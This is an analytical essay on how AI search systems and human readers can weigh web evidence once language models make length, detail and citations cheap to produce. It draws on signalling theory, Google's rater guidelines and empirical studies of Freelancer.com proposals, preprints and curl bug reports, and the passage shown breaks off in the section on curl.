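# How AI systems should weigh web evidence once effort no longer signals authenticity

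## What effort used to tell a reader, and how AI systems read the web

For most of the web's history, readers could judge how far to believe a stranger's text partly by how much effort it seemed to have taken. An effort cue is a feature of a text, such as length, detail, specificity, polish or citations, that used to take work to produce. Readers took these cues as a sign that the writer probably meant the text and knew something about its subject. Search engines built much the same assumption into their standards of quality. Language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce all of these features with almost no human effort. The same models also do a growing share of the reading, as they search the web for users, pick out pages and write answers from them. It is an open question how much weight these systems should give to a page that looks like hard work.

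Imagine a 4,000-word article on stripping lead paint from old window frames. Searching for the author's name turns up no employer, profile or other work. The article gives lead readings from one house's windows before and after the job, compares how long two chemical strippers took, warns against a particular mistake with a heat gun, and ends with thirty references.

A reader who came upon this page in 2015 could infer that somebody had spent days on it, and that this person had probably removed lead paint themselves, since anyone who only wanted advertising money would have found an easier way to get it. Even then, the inference could be wrong. Site owners copied other people's articles, companies paid for reviews, and some pages that took a lot of work defended conspiracy theories. But faking this page well would have taken nearly as much work as writing it honestly, and few people had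 a reason to bother on such an obscure subject.

Anyone can now have a language model write the same article in about a minute, including readings for a house that does not exist. The work visible in the text no longer shows whether the writer stripped the windows or typed one line of instructions. The detail still helps, but only because it gives the reader more to check, such as thirty references to follow and readings to compare with published ones.

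### What readers inferred from effort

When readers saw effort in a text, they inferred that a person wrote it, that the writer was sincere and informed, and that the claims were true, usually without separating these conclusions.

When a text showed effort, readers could so safely assume a person had written it that hardly anyone thought about it. Software before language models could fill in templates or swap synonyms in a copied article, but the results were mostly easy to recognize. Effort also made it likely that the writer was sincere and knew the subject, since people seldom spend days on something they neither mean nor understand unless someone pays them. The conclusion that the text was true was always the weakest, because it depended on the writer's sincerity and knowledge, and even a sincere, hard-working writer can be wrong.

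One of these conclusions can now be true of a text when the others are false. A model can write a correct article on lead paint because its training data included plenty of correct material on the subject. A chemist who writes poor English may run real experiments and have a model write them up, so the text is machine-worded but still informed. A person can also type every word of a false testimonial.

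Two terms distinguish such cases. Authenticity means that a text is what it presents itself as, written by the person or body named and from the knowledge it claims. Accuracy means that the claims in it are true, whoever or whatever wrote them. An honestly labelled machine-written summary is authentic. The invented lead readings are inauthentic even if they happen to be close to what a real house would have shown.

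Authenticity matters more when a claim is hard to check. Readers can check a claim about what level of lead is dangerous against published toxicology, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. But almost nobody can check a report of lead readings from the windows of a private house, so the report is useful only if a person was there and took them.

### Potthast's thesis

Potthast (2025), in *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, made the general point to researchers who build search systems. Martin Potthast, a computer scientist at the University of Kassel, gave the talk as a conference keynote in July 2025, and *SIGIR Forum*, a periodical of that research community, published it in December. Potthast is struck by how much digital society depended on writing being hard. An author's effort made a message more credible and conveyed sincerity. Now that writing is easy, text that looks laborious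 may have taken no effort, and readers are growing suspicious of authors. Some even treat frequent em dashes as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

From there Potthast argues that as language models take over searching, browsing and summarising, readers will still have mental work to do, but more of it will go into establishing whether a text is authentic. Potthast expects that future search systems will have to help with that work, while writers, readers and intermediaries settle into new habits.

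The claim that writing now takes little effort needs little defence. The claim about readers is a forecast, and some of the material in the same keynote counts against it. In 2020 Potthast and colleagues described a "dilemma of the direct answer", a choice between convenience and diligence, and worried that a single answer at the top of a results page tempts people to accept it at face value. Potthast's group later slipped advertisements into machine-written answers and showed them to people. When asked how informative the texts were, participants generally reported nothing wrong, and only about a third recognised the advertising. Potthast replies that people take more care as the stakes rise, and that it would be patronising to design systems that make them work harder for their own good. That may be right for someone choosing a cancer treatment, but for everyday questions it seems likelier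 that nobody will check authenticity unless the system does.

### Effort as an official criterion

Google long ago wrote the reader's intuition into policy. It pays outside vendors to supply people who score its search results, about 16,000 of them by its own count in 2023, and gives them a public manual, the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), the current edition dates from September 2025 and runs to 182 pages. Raters receive a search query and its results. They grade each page's quality from Lowest to Highest, based on the main content, the reputation of the site and its creators, and the experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust behind the page. They separately grade how well each result serves the person searching.

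In 2015 Google told its raters that high-quality content of any type takes significant time, effort, expertise or talent to create. Language models have undercut that premise for written text, but Google still uses effort as a criterion. Raters now assess a page's main content by its effort, originality, and talent or skill, and also by its accuracy if the page is informational. Google defines effort as "the extent to which a human being actively worked to create satisfying content". Translating a poem by hand qualifies, as does building a translation tool for others to use, but not running free text through existing translation software to make thousands of pages that nobody checks. Originality means offering something that other sites lack, or having published it first. Skill means enough competence to satisfy a visitor, and many pages need no special expertise.

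Google gave effort more prominence at the start of October 2026, when it added these attributes to its public advice for website owners. In the new text, quoted in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026), Google gives original analysis as an example of high effort and describes mass-producing text with generative AI without human oversight as little or no effort. Crediting other sources does not make up for the lack of original work.

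A rater sees only the published page, not the work that went into it. Zyppy's *Content Effort*, a newsletter article by a former Google rater for people who want their sites to rank well, says that Google cannot know how hard anyone worked and estimates it from the evidence on the page. The article recommends supplying evidence such as an account of the method, photographs, screenshots and interviews. One of its examples contrasts a page on the ten best protein powders with a page on the ten best "we've tested", complete with test results. This is good advice for someone who has tested the powders, but a model can write the second page as easily as the first for someone who has tested none. Although Google instructs raters to give the lowest grade to a page that falsely claims personal testing, a rater first has to find out that the claim is false.

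Mass-produced pages are easier to catch. Google has its raters look at several pages of a site when they suspect mass production, and the raters may give the lowest grade without knowing how the owner made the pages. Using generative AI does not by itself decide the grade. These rules work against five thousand near-identical pages but do much less against one carefully prompted article about window frames.

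The manual's worked examples also show that authenticity and accuracy can fail separately. An article on praying mantises gets the lowest grade for absurd errors, such as the claim that no snakes are poisonous, and according to the explanation it would get that grade however the text was produced. An article on moving babies from breast milk to whole milk gets the same grade because it is presented as advice for parents, while the site's terms of use describe the articles as partly machine-generated, experimental and unsuitable for the general public. The explanation cites no false statement in the advice, and a rater would have had to leave the page to find the problem.

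Rater guidelines influence search rankings only indirectly. Google's *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) said that ratings do not determine the rank of individual sites but help the company interpret its experiments. In May 2026 Google's John Mueller repeated, in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), that the guidelines are not a guide for search ranking. Raters compare results with and without a proposed change, and Google ran 124,942 such comparisons in 2023. Rijo notes that court records have since shown that the ratings also supply some of the data from which ranking systems learn. A leak of Google's technical documentation revealed a field called "contentEffort", described as a language model's estimate of the effort behind an article. Zyppy concedes that nobody outside Google knows whether the company uses this field, but if it does, a language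 model is estimating the human effort behind text that another model may have written.

### How web text reaches a model: pretraining

Web text reaches a language model through pretraining, before any user asks a question, and through retrieval, when a question arrives.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The developer starts with a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Software then strips out menus, advertisements and formatting, removes duplicates, and discards pages below some standard of quality. In training on the remaining text, the model predicts the next fragment, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next prediction slightly. After enough rounds, the model can reproduce much of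 what the pages contained, but it usually keeps no record of which page each piece of information came from.

A developer can judge credibility when choosing which sites to collect, when filtering pages, and when deciding how often each source should appear in the training data. Software scores individual pages during filtering, but only coarsely. *propella-1* (2026), a paper on labelling documents for training, describes a line of filters that reduce each document to a single quality score. For the multilingual collection FineWeb-2-HQ, researchers trained separate scoring programs for each language. For the JQL project, researchers used language models to rate the educational quality of texts in 35 languages, then trained smaller programs, which need less computing power, to imitate the ratings.

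A single number of this kind can't show that a page is clear and instructive but also made up. The lead-paint article would probably score well, because everything that makes it look educational is on its surface. Some researchers have added labels for the kind of text, such as narrative, informational or instructional. These labels separate a story from a manual, but they don't show whether the manual's writer ever did the job.

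Developers often keep a page's web address and date in their files, but in an ordinary training run the model receives the page's text without them. It receives the author's name only if the name appears in that text.

### How web text reaches a model: retrieval and search agents

An assistant with retrieval is a language model that answers questions using web pages or documents retrieved for each question. The system first turns the user's question into a search query, and a search engine ranks pages against that query. The system then takes the top few results, often cuts them into passages, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the pages.

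Credibility can be a factor at each step. The wording of a query favours some kinds of page, so a search for the safest way to remove lead paint and a search for the quickest will bring up different authors. Ranking matters more, because the model never sees what the search engine leaves out and because site owners try to influence rankings. Potthast reports a study of about 7,400 product-review queries. The study treated affiliate links, which pay the site when a reader buys, as a rough sign of superficial reviewing. On every search engine studied, review pages with such links made up a larger share of the top results than of a large general crawl. Google objected that the sample was tiny compared with its daily traffic. Even so, an assistant that reads the top results should not assume it has a fair sample of the web.

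When the passages reach the model, it can weigh them against each other and against what it learned in training. The result depends heavily on how much source information the system includes. Many systems pass on only the text of a passage, without its author, date or web address. The model then has little besides the wording, including its effort cues, to distinguish a health agency's page from the anonymous article about window frames. Other systems include a title and a link, which lets the model recognise a well-known site.

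In the last step, the model chooses what to repeat, how firmly to state it, and which page to cite. A citation lets the user verify a statement but, as Potthast points out, does not show which other pages the system found and did not use. Potthast compares the system to a reference librarian who searches, selects and summarises for the visitor. The visitor saves a great deal of work but loses the sense of how hard the question was and how anyone established the answer.

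A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. It runs the steps of retrieval in a loop, so each page it reads can prompt another query. This lets it make checks that a model given a fixed handful of passages cannot. An agent that lands on the lead-paint article can search for the author's name, open a few of the thirty references to see whether they exist and support the text, or look for a public health body's advice on heat guns. These checks take time and computing power, and the agent can instead stop at the first page that seems thorough.

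## Signalling theory: when a cue carries information and when it stops

Whether an agent is wrong to stop searching at a thorough-looking page depends on how much thoroughness still reveals about the writer. Signalling theory, developed by economists and biologists, explains when a receiver can learn something from a sender who may want to mislead them. The lead-paint article fits the theory well because the writer knows whether they stripped the windows, the reader doesn't, and honest writers and fabricators both want to be believed.

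### Spence's model

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the standard model, in which employers cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them but can see their education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A given amount of education is twice as burdensome for the less productive applicants, counting money, time and strain, and it makes nobody more productive. Even so, an employer who pays 2 to applicants with enough education and 1 to everyone else can end up paying everyone what they are worth, because only the more productive applicants find the higher wage worth the burden.

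The same numbers work for a web page. Suppose a writer gains 1 if readers believe the page, and let e measure how much careful detail the page contains. An honest writer has notes from the job and can produce the detail with an effort of e/2. A fabricator has to find out what plausible lead readings look like, which raises the effort to e.

If readers believe only pages with at least 1.5 units of detail, an honest writer spends 0.75 to gain 1 and comes out 0.25 ahead. A fabricator would spend 1.5 for the same gain and lose 0.5, so fabricators stay away and readers are right to trust the detail. At a threshold of 0.8, fabricators would also come out ahead. At 2.5, even honest writers would give up, because they would have to spend 1.25 to gain 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates honest writers from fabricators. Detail is then a costly signal, meaning it is informative because it costs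 more to send for those who lack the quality it indicates.

Once everyone has a tool that produces detail at a cost of 0.01e, reaching 1.5 costs 0.015, so everyone does it. Demanding more detail doesn't help readers, because everyone gains by meeting any threshold below 100 and nobody gains by meeting one above it. Economists call this pooling. Good and bad senders send the same signal, so the receiver can't use it to tell them apart.

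Detail can separate honest writers from fabricators even when it takes little effort, as long as it takes fabricators more. If a unit of detail takes an honest writer effort *a* and a fabricator effort *b*, thresholds between 1/*b* and 1/*a* separate them. A tool that cut the effort a hundredfold for everyone, but still left fabricators needing twice as much as honest writers, would leave a working range of thresholds between 100 and 200. If detail required the full e from everyone, writing would be laborious and no threshold would work.

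Raising a signal's cost makes it more credible only if the cost rises more for dishonest senders than for honest ones. People often omit this condition when they summarise signalling theory. For example, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, state as a core prediction of the theory that a signal becomes more credible as its cost rises.

A signal may not work even if some senders can produce it more easily than others. Spence considers a case where education is available only in amounts of one unit or three. One unit doesn't distinguish the productive applicants, and three are too expensive even for them, so education can't work as a signal. Readers' limited time creates a similar problem for text, because a signal that needs 100 units of text to distinguish senders is useless if nobody reads past ten.

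Writers may also keep producing a cue after it has stopped carrying information. Suppose half of all writers are fabricators, and readers dismiss every thin page but give detailed pages an even chance. A detailed page is then worth 0.5 to its writer, and everyone keeps writing detailed pages as long as the effort they take is less than that. Spence reached the same conclusion about jobs, where an educational requirement can persist even though it gives employers no information. This may partly explain why web pages stay long and polished.

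Employers in Spence's model eventually correct their mistakes because they see how the people they hire perform. Web readers seldom learn whether a stranger's lead readings were real, so they may go on trusting a cue long after it has stopped carrying information.

Zhu and Molnar found signs of such a lag. They showed 647 American adults an email in a hypothetical scenario and asked what they thought of the sender. Participants who knew that AI had written the email judged the sender more harshly. Those who heard nothing about AI judged the sender almost the same as those who knew that a person had written it, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Participants evidently didn't apply what they knew from their own use of AI, though people may be warier of an anonymous web page than of an email from a colleague or friend.

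### Honest signals that cost nothing

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, put it into mathematical form. In one of Grafen's examples, advertising raises a male's probability of surviving to a power. Increasing the power from 1 to 2 lowers a strong male's probability from 0.8 to 0.64, a loss of a fifth, and a weak male's from 0.2 to 0.04, a loss of four fifths. Extra mates can make up for the strong male's loss much more easily than for the weak male's, so better males advertise more and females can judge quality from the display. As in Spence's model, females could learn nothing from the display if it harmed good and bad males equally.

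Grafen also allowed for cheats. If some males can advertise with less sacrifice than others of the same quality, females have to allow for this when they interpret the display. Grafen calls this "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal", because even a few cheats make the signal less informative. Too many destroy it. The first people to pass off machine-written articles as their own experience were in much the same position as these males. While there were few of them, readers could go on trusting detailed articles almost as much as before.

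*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honest signalling doesn't have to involve waste, contrary to Grafen's conclusion that honest persuasion always does. In its simplest example, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then signals truthfully and loses nothing by doing so. Lying must still carry a penalty, but if the penalty is severe enough to deter all lying, no animal suffers it.

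A male sparrow's black bib is a classic, though disputed, example of a badge of fighting ability. It takes very few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Sparrows can test a rival by coming closer or starting a fight, but a peahen can't test a peacock's genes before mating, so she has to rely on a display that takes a lot of resources to produce.

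Human language mostly works like the bib, since a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. If the dealer claims 30, the buyer may sue or ruin the dealer's reputation, but no buyer will bother to punish a claim of 10, even though it is just as false.

The same paper offers an explanation for why effort was a fragile signal. When the cost lies in producing a signal, senders keep looking for easier ways to produce it, and these can eventually make the signal uninformative. Senders can't avoid a cost that receivers impose by finding an easier way to produce the signal. For example, language models have made it easier to write a false advertisement, but they haven't reduced the damages a court can award for one.

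Readers can deter fabrication without checking every page if the penalty for being caught is large. Suppose writing takes almost no effort, a fabricator gains 1 when nobody checks the page, and readers who do check it impose a loss of 9. If they check one page in ten, the fabricator's average gain and average loss are both 0.9, so any higher rate makes fabrication a net loss. If the fabricator publishes anonymously and can abandon the site without loss, fabrication brings a net gain unless readers check every page.

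Punishment can also fall on honest senders. Lachmann and colleagues show that this happens when receivers sometimes mistake honest signals for dishonest ones. Readers who reject any text with frequent em dashes, for example, punish people who have always written that way. Lachmann and colleagues also expect costly signals to survive in one-time encounters, for claims that nobody can verify, and where a lie gains more than the likely punishment takes away. An anonymous article about one family's windows may meet all three conditions, so its readers had particular reason to rely on effort as a signal and now have few substitutes for it.

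The two-cost version of the theory leaves out differences in what senders stand to gain. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that biologists should abandon the handicap principle and consider each sender's whole trade-off between costs and benefits. Senders of different quality who face the same trade-off will make the same choice, so their signals won't distinguish them. The paper cites a 2022 experimental game in which people signalled honestly whenever the trade-off depended on their condition, whether honest signals were costly, free or immediately beneficial.

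### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

A message can be informative even when it costs nothing to send and nobody can punish a lie. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and can tell the receiver more when their interests are closer.

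Suppose a reviewer knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and wants readers to think it is 10 points better than it is. Readers can't rely on an exact score, because the reviewer would inflate it, but the reviewer can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 30. Readers will guess 15 if they hear "below" and 65 if they hear "above". If the true quality is 30, the reviewer wants readers to think 40, which is halfway between the two guesses, so either message is equally good. The reviewer prefers the guess of 15 at any lower quality and 65 at any higher quality, and so has no reason to lie. No finer scale would be credible, and if the reviewer wanted to add 25 points or more, readers could learn nothing from the review.

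A health agency that wants what its readers want can inform them with two plain sentences, regardless of how much effort the sentences took or whether a person or a model worded them. But readers have to know who issued the sentences and what that party wants, and a fabricator can easily pretend to be a disinterested agency.

Another possibility is that the sender can hide facts but not misstate them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman in this position, perhaps because buyers can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If products are graded A, B or C in a test, a seller with an A will show it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a B or a C, so a seller with a B will show it too, and buyers can infer that any seller who stays silent has a C. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that withheld information is very unfavourable,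 and the seller's best response is to disclose everything. The argument holds only if disclosure is free and buyers notice that something is missing.

Readers can reason in the same way about the page on protein powders "we've tested". A real tester could easily show receipts and name the laboratory, so readers can fairly count their absence as evidence against the page. But Milgrom's salesman can't misreport, and an AI model can invent a receipt, so a receipt counts as disclosure only if someone can confirm it with the shop.

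Grafen describes a biological counterpart with an analogy from sport. Athletes' fitness is easier to judge when they run a race than when they lounge in the dressing room. The effort the race takes is irrelevant, because the observer sees their fitness directly and doesn't have to infer it from their willingness to exert themselves.

### The same argument in likelihood ratios

Real cues seldom separate senders perfectly, so it helps to measure how much information a cue carries. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, a reader multiplies the prior odds of the claim by this ratio to get the updated odds. Milgrom calls a signal neutral when it is equally probable whatever the truth, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

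A page is genuine here if its writer had the experience it describes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in five on some subject is genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Before language models, 60% of genuine pages and 10% of fabricated ones were rich in detail. The ratio was 6, so a detailed page had odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of being genuine. After language models, 95% of genuine pages and 90% of fabricated ones are rich in detail. The ratio falls to about 1.06, and a detailed page has about a 21% chance of being genuine, barely above the 20% a reader would assume without opening it.

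For 100 pages, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Genuine | Fabricated | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, before | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Not detailed, before | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Detailed, after | 19 | 72 | 21% |
| Not detailed, after | 1 | 8 | 11% |

A lack of detail is still evidence that a page is fabricated, so a model or person who rejects thin pages is making a sound inference. Genuine pages lack detail 5% of the time and fabricated ones 10%, a ratio of 0.5, which is close to the earlier ratio of 0.44. But a reader could once discount 80 pages out of 100 for lacking detail and can now discount only nine.

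This calculation holds the share of genuine pages fixed, which is optimistic because fabricators can also publish more when writing takes little effort. If they publish four times as many pages, the prior odds that a page is genuine fall from 1:4 to 1:16, and even a cue that kept its old likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the chance that a page is genuine to only 27%.

### Was effort ever good evidence?

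Propaganda and search spam also took work, so effort may never have deserved a ratio near 6. Spence's model assumes that everyone gains the same amount from being believed, which is false of propagandists. If a fabricator gains 5, no threshold that honest writers are willing to meet will keep that fabricator out. Számadó and colleagues point to birds that feign a broken wing. The act draws predators towards the bird, but the benefit outweighs the danger.

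The objection is right about subjects where deceivers have much to gain, such as elections and dietary supplements, because effort there mainly showed that someone had money to spend. The objection is much weaker for obscure subjects such as window frames, where fabricators had little to gain. Language models have therefore probably done the most damage on these obscure subjects, where readers had the most reason to trust a careful page and the least practice in doubting one.

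The objection is also stronger for accuracy, which effort never indicated well, than for sincerity. But effort did carry information. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that carefully tailored job proposals on Freelancer.com predicted successful work before language models spread and stopped doing so afterwards.

### What independent sources add

A reader who distrusts one page will usually look for another. The second page adds more if the two are independent, meaning that their reports rest on separate observations rather than a shared origin.

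Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance of being true. Each page on the subject has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, a ratio of 4. If three writers each investigate the claim independently, the probability that all three pages support it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if it is false, a ratio of 64. Three supporting pages therefore raise the odds to 64 to 9, an 88% chance that the claim is true.

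If two of the pages copied the third, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so each copy has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The combined ratio stays at 4, the odds become 4 to 9, and the chance is 31%.

A reader usually doesn't know whether one page copied another, and that possibility alone takes away much of the value of their agreement. Suppose there is an even chance that each of the other two pages copied the first, and that otherwise its writer investigated independently. Once the first page supports the claim, another page will agree with probability 90% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. The three pages together then have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which leaves the probability of the claim at 50%.

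Copying used to be fairly easy to spot because the wording matched. Rewording a page with a model takes no effort, so differences in wording no longer show that two writers worked separately. One party can also produce a synthetic consensus, a set of agreeing pages that look unrelated, with little more effort than one page takes. Sources can also lack independence without anyone being dishonest. Three homeowners may all use the same faulty lead test, or ask the same language model the same question and publish its mistake on three unrelated sites. An assistant that only counts agreeing pages will mistake such pages for independent evidence. Researchers have begun to test how much repetition sways language models.

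The same caution applies to cues within a page. Length, detail and references may each have a small likelihood ratio, but a single prompt can produce all three. Multiplying their ratios as if the cues were independent would count the same evidence several times.

### Testing a cue

The theory's test for any cue is whether a fabricator would have to spend or risk more to produce it than an honest source would. The comparison has to include whatever the fabricator could lose if someone finds out.

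The length of a page is no longer evidence that its writer did the work it describes, because a language model can produce 4,000 words just as easily for a fabricator. Length might even count slightly against a page, since an honest writer eventually runs out of things to report.

Exact figures used to favour honest writers, even though measuring lead takes longer than making up a number. People who had stripped their own windows often had readings already, while a fabricator had to learn what readings would look right. A model can now supply plausible readings, so figures that nobody can check have lost most of their value as evidence. Figures that can be checked against other records remain more useful. For example, anyone can compare a rainfall total for a named town and date with the weather service's data.

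A reference list used to show that the writer had at least found the literature. Now producing the list takes the same effort whether or not the writer has done so, and readers can tell only by opening the references. They can spot an invented reference at once, but a real one that doesn't support the text takes longer to catch because they have to read it. Even thirty sound references on the dangers of lead would support the article's general advice without showing that its author had ever owned a heat gun.

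Putting a name at the top of a page also takes no effort. An accountable author is someone readers can find and who would lose something if the page turned out to be false. Spence makes this point about the 1973 article itself, noting that an author who expects to return to the "essay market" has a reason to describe an essay accurately. Readers impose that loss, so it doesn't shrink when writing becomes easier. Because a fabricator can borrow a real person's name, the reader has to confirm independently that this person wrote the page, which an assistant that receives only a passage of text can't do.

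A long public record is even better evidence. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they can't, and counts a past record as an index because nobody can change it retrospectively. A fabricator who starts today would need ten years to match an honest source's ten-year record. The site's own dates don't prove when it published something, so the reader needs copies that an outside archive or library made at the time. Fabricators can also buy an old site along with its history for much less than ten years of work would cost. Even a genuine record is good evidence of accuracy only if someone has checked what the source published.

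Details pass the test most clearly when a third party can check them. If the author of the lead-paint article sent paint samples to a laboratory, adding the laboratory's name and the report number takes a few seconds. A fabricator who gives the same details has to get the laboratory to lie or hope that nobody asks it. This difference doesn't depend on how hard the article was to write, so the details are just as informative when a chemist had a model do the writing. The check does depend on someone finding the laboratory independently of the article and asking it, because a fabricator can also put up a website for a laboratory that doesn't exist.

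## What happened where written effort was the signal: hiring, science and software

Employers, scientific journals and software projects have long judged strangers partly by their writing, and they usually learn more about them later. An employer sees whether the work gets done, referees reach a verdict on a paper, and programmers can find out whether a reported flaw exists. Researchers can therefore compare how well texts predicted these outcomes before and after language models made writing easy.

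### Job proposals on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs such as building a website, and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied the platform's internal records of 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four concerned general qualities, such as clear English. The job-specific points counted double, and a proposal lost all of them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. Galdin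 and Silbert measured effort separately, as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the proposal. Before language models, this time averaged only about a minute and a half, so even a small amount of work could serve as a signal.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals highly. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring, about three points on a scale of 0 to 18, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because the same worker wrote more tailored ones when spending longer on them, and among workers who got jobs, those who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish with a five-star rating.

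By spring 2024 the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. The value employers placed on an extra standard deviation of tailoring had fallen to about $15. Each extra point of tailoring had previously been associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star rating, but now there was no detectable association. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to make an effect even a third of the old size unlikely.

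Among workers who wrote proposals with the AI tool, those who took longer tended to submit less tailored text. Perhaps the tool's draft already matched the job post closely, and their edits weakened that match.

Effort still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent, and the text no longer showed it. The proposals' scores varied more than before, whereas in the simplest case of pooling the proposals would all have become alike. But differences in score no longer indicated who would do the job well.

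These results are all observed, but Galdin and Silbert's figures for who would lose and gain work come from a simulation. They built a model like Spence's, used the earlier data to estimate workers' abilities from their bids and effort, and calculated what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers can compare little except price. Reviews and other visible characteristics don't help much, because they explain only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

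### How employers adjusted

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines the same platform around the launch of its AI tool on 19 April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Only workers on certain paid plans had access, and employers couldn't see who used it.

This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change among workers who didn't gain access from the change among workers who did, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Since workers with access used the tool for only about a fifth of their applications, the estimated effect of using it was larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. Tailoring rose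 most among workers who had previously written the most generic proposals. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so these estimates depend on the assumption that its effects on the two groups had settled by then.

Cui and colleagues' best-known figure, a 52% fall in how strongly tailoring predicted callbacks, comes from a simpler comparison of the whole market before and after the launch. A callback here means the employer opens a private conversation with an applicant. This comparison has no control group, so GPT-4 and general publicity about AI may explain part of the fall. The fall appeared in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%, compared with 28.5% for the others).

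Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in proposals written without the platform's tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these proposals and by 70% for those written with the tool. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who still did their own tailoring probably lost part of its benefit because employers couldn't tell them apart from workers who used AI.

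Employers turned instead to work histories. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%, although the link between final offers and the score didn't change noticeably. Reputation is a sensible replacement because a worker can't quickly generate a list of satisfied customers. But it favours established workers over newcomers, who could once make up for a short record with a careful proposal.

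Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, or in wages. This doesn't clearly conflict with the simulation, in which the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and wages by 5%. A market can fill nearly as many jobs with less able people. Neither study directly measured whether the people hired were less able, since Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from how workers applied and Cui and colleagues didn't estimate it.

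### Scientific papers

Scientific writing also used to reflect the work behind it, though loosely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To find authors who used language models, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those that GPT-3.5 favoured when rewriting older abstracts. Once authors showed signs of using a model, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive.

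Kusumegi and colleagues then measured how complex the writing was by the length of its sentences and words. As a stand-in for quality, they checked whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of language-model use, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

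Complexity counted against a paper here, although signalling theory suggests it should have become uninformative. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak science. This could happen if authors with weaker results let the model do more of the writing. But referees may also have recognised the style and marked it down regardless of the science, and the study can't separate these explanations. Its detector also misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and the data end before the release of today's much more capable models.

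Complex English was never a fair test of research, because it also depended on the author's fluency. Among authors who adopted language models, those with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to an author's reputation and institution instead. That would disadvantage newcomers, much as on Freelancer.com, and could reverse some of the gains for researchers with weaker English.

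### Bug reports to the curl project

The volunteers and developers behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions, first struggled with machine-written security reports and later found most of them useful. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. A detailed report was once a sign that someone had spent hours studying the code, but then fabricated ones began to arrive.

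In his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, examined one of these reports. He found that it named a function that didn't exist, described a crash that didn't happen and included a made-up session with a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. These details served the same purpose as the lead readings from an imaginary house, but the curl team could check them.

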